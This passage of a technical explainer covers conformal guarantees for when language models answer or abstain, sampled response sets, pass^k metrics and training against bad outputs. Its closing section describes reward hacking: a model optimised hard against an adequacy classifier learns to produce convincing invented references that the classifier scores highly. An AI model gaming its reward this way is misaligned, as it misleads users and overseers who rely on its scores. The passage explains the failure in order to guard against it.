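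That probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can lead to a higher rate. A stricter method limits this risk by adding $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed error rate, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding the limit. For $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 independent prompts, this adds 0.039. The threshold of 0.7 then fails, at 0.083 + 0.039 = 0.122, so a threshold of 0.9 is needed.

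Both versions limit the share of all prompts that receive a wrong answer. A system that answers only 5% of prompts, and gets them all wrong, therefore satisfies a 5% limit. Xu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) that the error rate among delivered answers is more useful, because users can see whether they received an answer. In the example, with a threshold of 0.7, the system answers 8.3% of all prompts wrongly, but 12.8% of the answers it delivers are wrong.

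Xu and colleagues bound the precision using Bayes' rule:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{share of right answers delivered} \times \text{accuracy}}{\text{coverage}}.$$

At the threshold of 0.7, the precision of the delivered answers is 0.80 × 0.71 / 0.65 = 0.87. They replace the share of right answers delivered with a lower bound and the coverage with an upper bound, but use the observed accuracy as if it were exact. With 1,000 prompts, the accuracy has a margin of error of almost 3 points, so the result is closer to a good estimate than to a strict guarantee. A simpler approach is to fix the threshold, apply it to fresh prompts and compute a confidence interval for the precision. If 567 of 650 delivered answers are right, the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 0.85.

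All these conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration prompts and the new prompt would be equally likely in any order. This assumption fails if users start asking about a new subject. The guarantees also hold only on average across prompts, so a 10% error rate could mean 2% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. They depend on the correctness labels too, as *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) stresses for models that write database queries. If a judge accepts every right answer and one in five wrong ones, a true error rate of 10% appears as 8%.

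Prompts with several acceptable answers need labels that credit all of them. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a match function to decide whether a response is as good as the reference. For "Tell me a European capital", London matches Paris. But their confidence score counts how many sampled responses resemble one another. If only responses with the same meaning count as similar, a model that names a different capital each time gets a low score, and the system withholds good answers. The guarantee still holds, because it applies to any score, but coverage falls. Using the adequacy probability as the score instead should preserve more coverage on such prompts, if its classifier accepts all the good answers.

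### Guarantees for a set of responses

A system can also deliver several responses and guarantee that at least one is acceptable. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set one response at a time:

1. Sample a response from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to a response already in the set.
3. Stop if the estimated confidence in the set is high enough. Otherwise, sample again, up to a fixed limit.

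The steps involve three thresholds, and the calibration prompts show which combinations work. A combination fails on a prompt if the set it produces contains no acceptable response. Suppose the goal is a failure rate below 20%. With 100 prompts, a combination passes at the 95% level only if it fails on 13 or fewer, because a combination with a true failure rate of 20% would do that less than 5% of the time. Testing several combinations requires a correction. If no combination passes, the system doesn't produce a set.

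Quach and colleagues tested this on X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA, with at most 20 samples per prompt. The average failure rate never exceeded its target. On TriviaQA, using the model's own probabilities to decide when to stop sampling produced sets less than half as large, on average, as those produced by taking a fixed number of samples.

Open-ended prompts are not a problem, since any acceptable response counts. But a set of five responses counts as a success even if only one is good, and the user has to work out which one. A set can also succeed without covering every reading of an ambiguous question.

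A set can't contain an acceptable response that the model never produced. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) measures this limit by generating five clarified versions of each question, sampling ten answers to each and grouping all 50 by meaning. The guarantee can't exceed the share of questions for which some group matches the reference answer. With Qwen3-8B, that share was 81% on TriviaQA and 37% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The sets reached those limits but fell short of the 90% target.

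Azizi then trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the samples would contain the reference answer. The sets contained it for 74% of questions with a positive prediction, compared with 65% of all questions, but this was still well below the target. Using a larger model raised the share of questions with a match only slightly, from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-32B.

Letting the system abstain makes the target attainable, but the system often abstains unnecessarily. In a separate test, a set counted as a success if it contained the reference answer, or if it carried an abstention label and no sample matched the reference. The success rate was 92%, but the system abstained on 46% of questions, and the reference answer was missing from the samples in only 57% of those cases.

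For ambiguous questions such as "What is the capital of South Africa?", Azizi attributes variation in answers between clarified versions of the question to ambiguity, and variation within each version to the model's ignorance. The ambiguity measure agreed only weakly with human labels (AUROC 0.53 to 0.63). Guarantees for sets of free-text answers exist, but they currently depend on the model finding an answer and don't reliably distinguish an ambiguous question from a hard one.

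### Reading the score together with semantic entropy

The score helps decide whether to deliver an answer, and semantic entropy can help decide what else to do. Together they give four cases:

| Responses | Likely explanation | Reasonable action |
|---|---|---|
| Varied and adequate | The prompt has several good answers | Deliver one, offer several, or ask what the user meant |
| Varied and inadequate | The model lacks the knowledge and is guessing | Look up documents and try again, or withhold |
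| Uniform and adequate | The model knows the answer | Deliver it |
| Uniform and inadequate | The model has a consistent false belief | Withhold, and consult a different model or a person |

In the last case, sampling again from the same model would mostly repeat the mistake.

Ilia and Aziz suggest the first two readings as future work. They expect high entropy with a high score to identify prompts where the model reproduces the range of plausible answers well, and high entropy with a low score to identify prompts it is ignorant about. They don't test either reading or any of the actions in the table, and they don't count how often the fourth case occurs.

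Evidence from related methods is limited. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that information about a question's ambiguity makes entropy better at predicting errors. Azizi simulated sending the most uncertain questions to a source that always answers correctly. Choosing questions by the variation within their clarified versions beat choosing at random in 17 of 18 tests. That supports using variation to decide when to get help, but he warns that his measures alone don't establish the benefits of clarifying, looking up documents or abstaining.

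In the first case, the classifier may instead have accepted guesses that can't all be right, like the obscure painter's ten birth years earlier. One should check for this before treating a prompt as open-ended. Similarly, if the responses are uniform but the score is low, the classifier may have misread the question and rejected the same good answer ten times. A second judge is worth using here.

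When the score is near the middle, total entropy can be misleading. Suppose a model is asked "What is a date?" ten times. It describes the fruit five times and gives a different nonsensical answer each of the other five times. The entropy is high, but there is only one good answer to offer. Computing the entropy of only the accepted responses avoids this problem.

### Choosing among the judged samples

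Computing PROBAR produces a set of judged responses, and a system could deliver one of those instead of the greedy response. Ilia and Aziz tried this on their 50 hand-labelled questions. They picked a random response from those the classifier had accepted, abstained if there were none, and averaged the precision over ten runs. The table compares the results with the greedy response and, using counts implied by their published rates, with two other quantities:

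| Model | Adequate share of all samples | Greedy precision | Precision of a random accepted response | Adequate share of all accepted samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| OPT-13B | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| OPT-30B | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Precision rose for two models compared with the greedy response, stayed the same for one and fell for one. With 50 questions, a difference of 0.06 is only three answers, and Ilia and Aziz had chosen the classifier using the same questions.

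Abstention makes even these differences hard to interpret. The greedy method answers all 50 questions, while the other method skips those with no accepted response, which are probably harder than average. Ilia and Aziz don't report how many it skipped. Suppose it skipped eight questions for OPT-2.7B, and the greedy response was right on one of them. The greedy response would then be right on 29 of the other 42, a precision of 0.69, and the apparent gain from 0.60 to 0.63 would be a loss on the questions both methods answered. A fair comparison would use the same questions for both methods, or let both abstain equally often.

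The last column shows why the gains are small. Picking an accepted response at random can't do much better than the classifier's precision, which is close to greedy accuracy for these models. The method looks much more useful for a product that samples its responses. For OPT-30B, about half of the samples are adequate, compared with 74% of the responses the method delivers.

For a product that uses greedy decoding, it may be better to run the classifier on the greedy response and withhold the response if the classifier rejects it. If the classifier's error rates on OPT-30B's samples also held for OPT-30B's greedy responses, this would give a precision of about 0.86 at a coverage of 63%. The published experiment doesn't include this option.

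### Converting the score for repeated use

Many products run the same prompt more than once. If the responses are independent, the probability that all $k$ are adequate is $p^k$, and the probability that at least one is adequate is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.9$ and $k = 8$, the first is 0.43 and the second is almost exactly 1. With $p = 0.5$ and the same $k$, they are 0.004 and 0.996.

Benchmarks call the probability that all $k$ responses are adequate pass^k, and the probability that at least one is adequate pass@k. They usually average these over many tasks, and neither average can be computed from average accuracy alone. For example, two prompts with $p = 1$ and $p = 0.8$ have an average $p$ of 0.9. Their average pass^8 is 0.58, while $0.9^8$ is only 0.43.

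Estimating pass^k by raising PROBAR to the power $k$ gives results that are too high on average. If the true $p$ is 0.9, ten samples give an average estimate of 0.55 for pass^8. An unbiased alternative is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain only adequate responses. If $m$ of $N$ responses are adequate, this is

$$\binom{m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

With ten samples, the estimate of pass^8 is 0.20 if nine responses are adequate and 1 if all ten are, so it is still very noisy. Small errors in $p$ also matter, because raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.95 increases pass^8 from 0.43 to 0.66.

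HealthBench's worst-at-k is the expected score of the worst of $k$ responses. If responses score only 1 or 0, it equals $p^k$, but with rubric scores it also reflects how bad the failures are. Suppose a model's responses score 0.9 with probability 0.9 and 0.2 otherwise. The average score is 0.83, but worst-at-8 is 0.50. If the weaker responses scored 0.7 instead, worst-at-8 would be 0.79. With a threshold of 0.8, pass^8 is 0.43 in both cases.

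The choice depends on what happens to a bad response:

- Pass^k suits a service in which every response reaches someone, such as an agent that handles the same kind of refund for many customers.
- Pass@k suits tasks in which something reliable picks out the good response, such as a unit test for code. Without such a check it is far too optimistic. At $p = 0.5$, eight drafts almost certainly include a good one, but a user who picks at random still gets a bad one half the time.
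- Worst-at-k suits long responses whose failures vary in severity, such as medical advice.

The pass@k formula also gives the number of samples needed for one success. In a simplified example, Quach and colleagues note that the chance of no acceptable response falls to $\varepsilon$ after $\ln \varepsilon / \ln(1-p)$ samples. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that means 5 samples at $p = 0.5$ and 29 at $p = 0.1$. They add that $p$ is unknown in practice.

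### Training a model against unwanted responses

Instead of withholding bad responses, developers can train the model to produce fewer of them. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which samples responses from the model, scores them with a reward model and makes high-scoring responses more likely. This becomes less efficient as bad responses become rarer, because training directly reduces a response's probability only when that response is sampled.

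Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe. They train a second model to find bad responses that the main model might still give. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the second model aims for a distribution proportional to

$$p(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)},$$

which favours responses that have a low reward but are still fairly likely under the main model. Training then lowers the main model's probability of these responses, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

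In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with two tokens, and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. RePULSe made bad outputs much less likely than ordinary reinforcement learning did, with nearly the same average reward. Zhao and colleagues also trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. For the same number of samples, RePULSe generally gave a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of bad responses. These models are small, and their responses were at most 100 tokens long. Earlier in training, RePULSe did worse than ordinary methods that had made twice as many updates.

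Another weakness of the larger tests is that the same reward model guided the training and defined a bad response, as one with a reward below −5 or −7. The results therefore show that the models produced fewer low-reward responses, which is weaker evidence of improvement than a separate measure would give. The DistilGPT2 test avoids this problem because a toxicity classifier supplied the reward and the word list measured the outcome.

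### Optimising against the classifier

The same problem arises if an adequacy classifier both trains a model and supplies its PROBAR score. Training then rewards the classifier's mistakes as well as good responses. A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from its original distribution $p_0$. If the reward is the classifier's probability of "adequate", written $a(x,y)$, the ideal result of such training is proportional to

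$$p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta a(x,y)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

Suppose 70% of a model's responses to a prompt are good, and the classifier gives them a probability of 0.90. Another 28% are obviously bad and get 0.10. The last 2% contain convincing invented references and get 0.99. The classifier accepts anything above 0.5. The results are:

| Training | PROBAR | True adequacy probability |
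|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| $\beta = 10$ | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| $\beta = 50$ | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Moderate training helps a great deal by removing the obviously bad responses. Stronger training exploits the small difference between scores of 0.90 and 0.99 until most responses contain invented references. PROBAR is 1.00 after both, so it can't show when the training has gone too far.

Rewarding only the yes-or-no verdict would be safer in this example, because good responses and invented references would then become more likely by the same factor. That protection depends on the penalty, because without it the model can drift towards whichever accepted responses it finds first. Even without training, generating hundreds of responses and delivering the one with the highest classifier probability favours the classifier's mistakes, and so does repeatedly rewriting a system prompt to raise the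 score.

The best precaution is to measure the result with something not used in the optimisation, such as a judge from another model family or, better, human labels on new responses. If the classifier's score keeps rising while the independent measure stalls or falls, the optimisation should stop. Training changes the model, so the classifier then needs validating again, and any threshold or conformal guarantee needs recalibrating.
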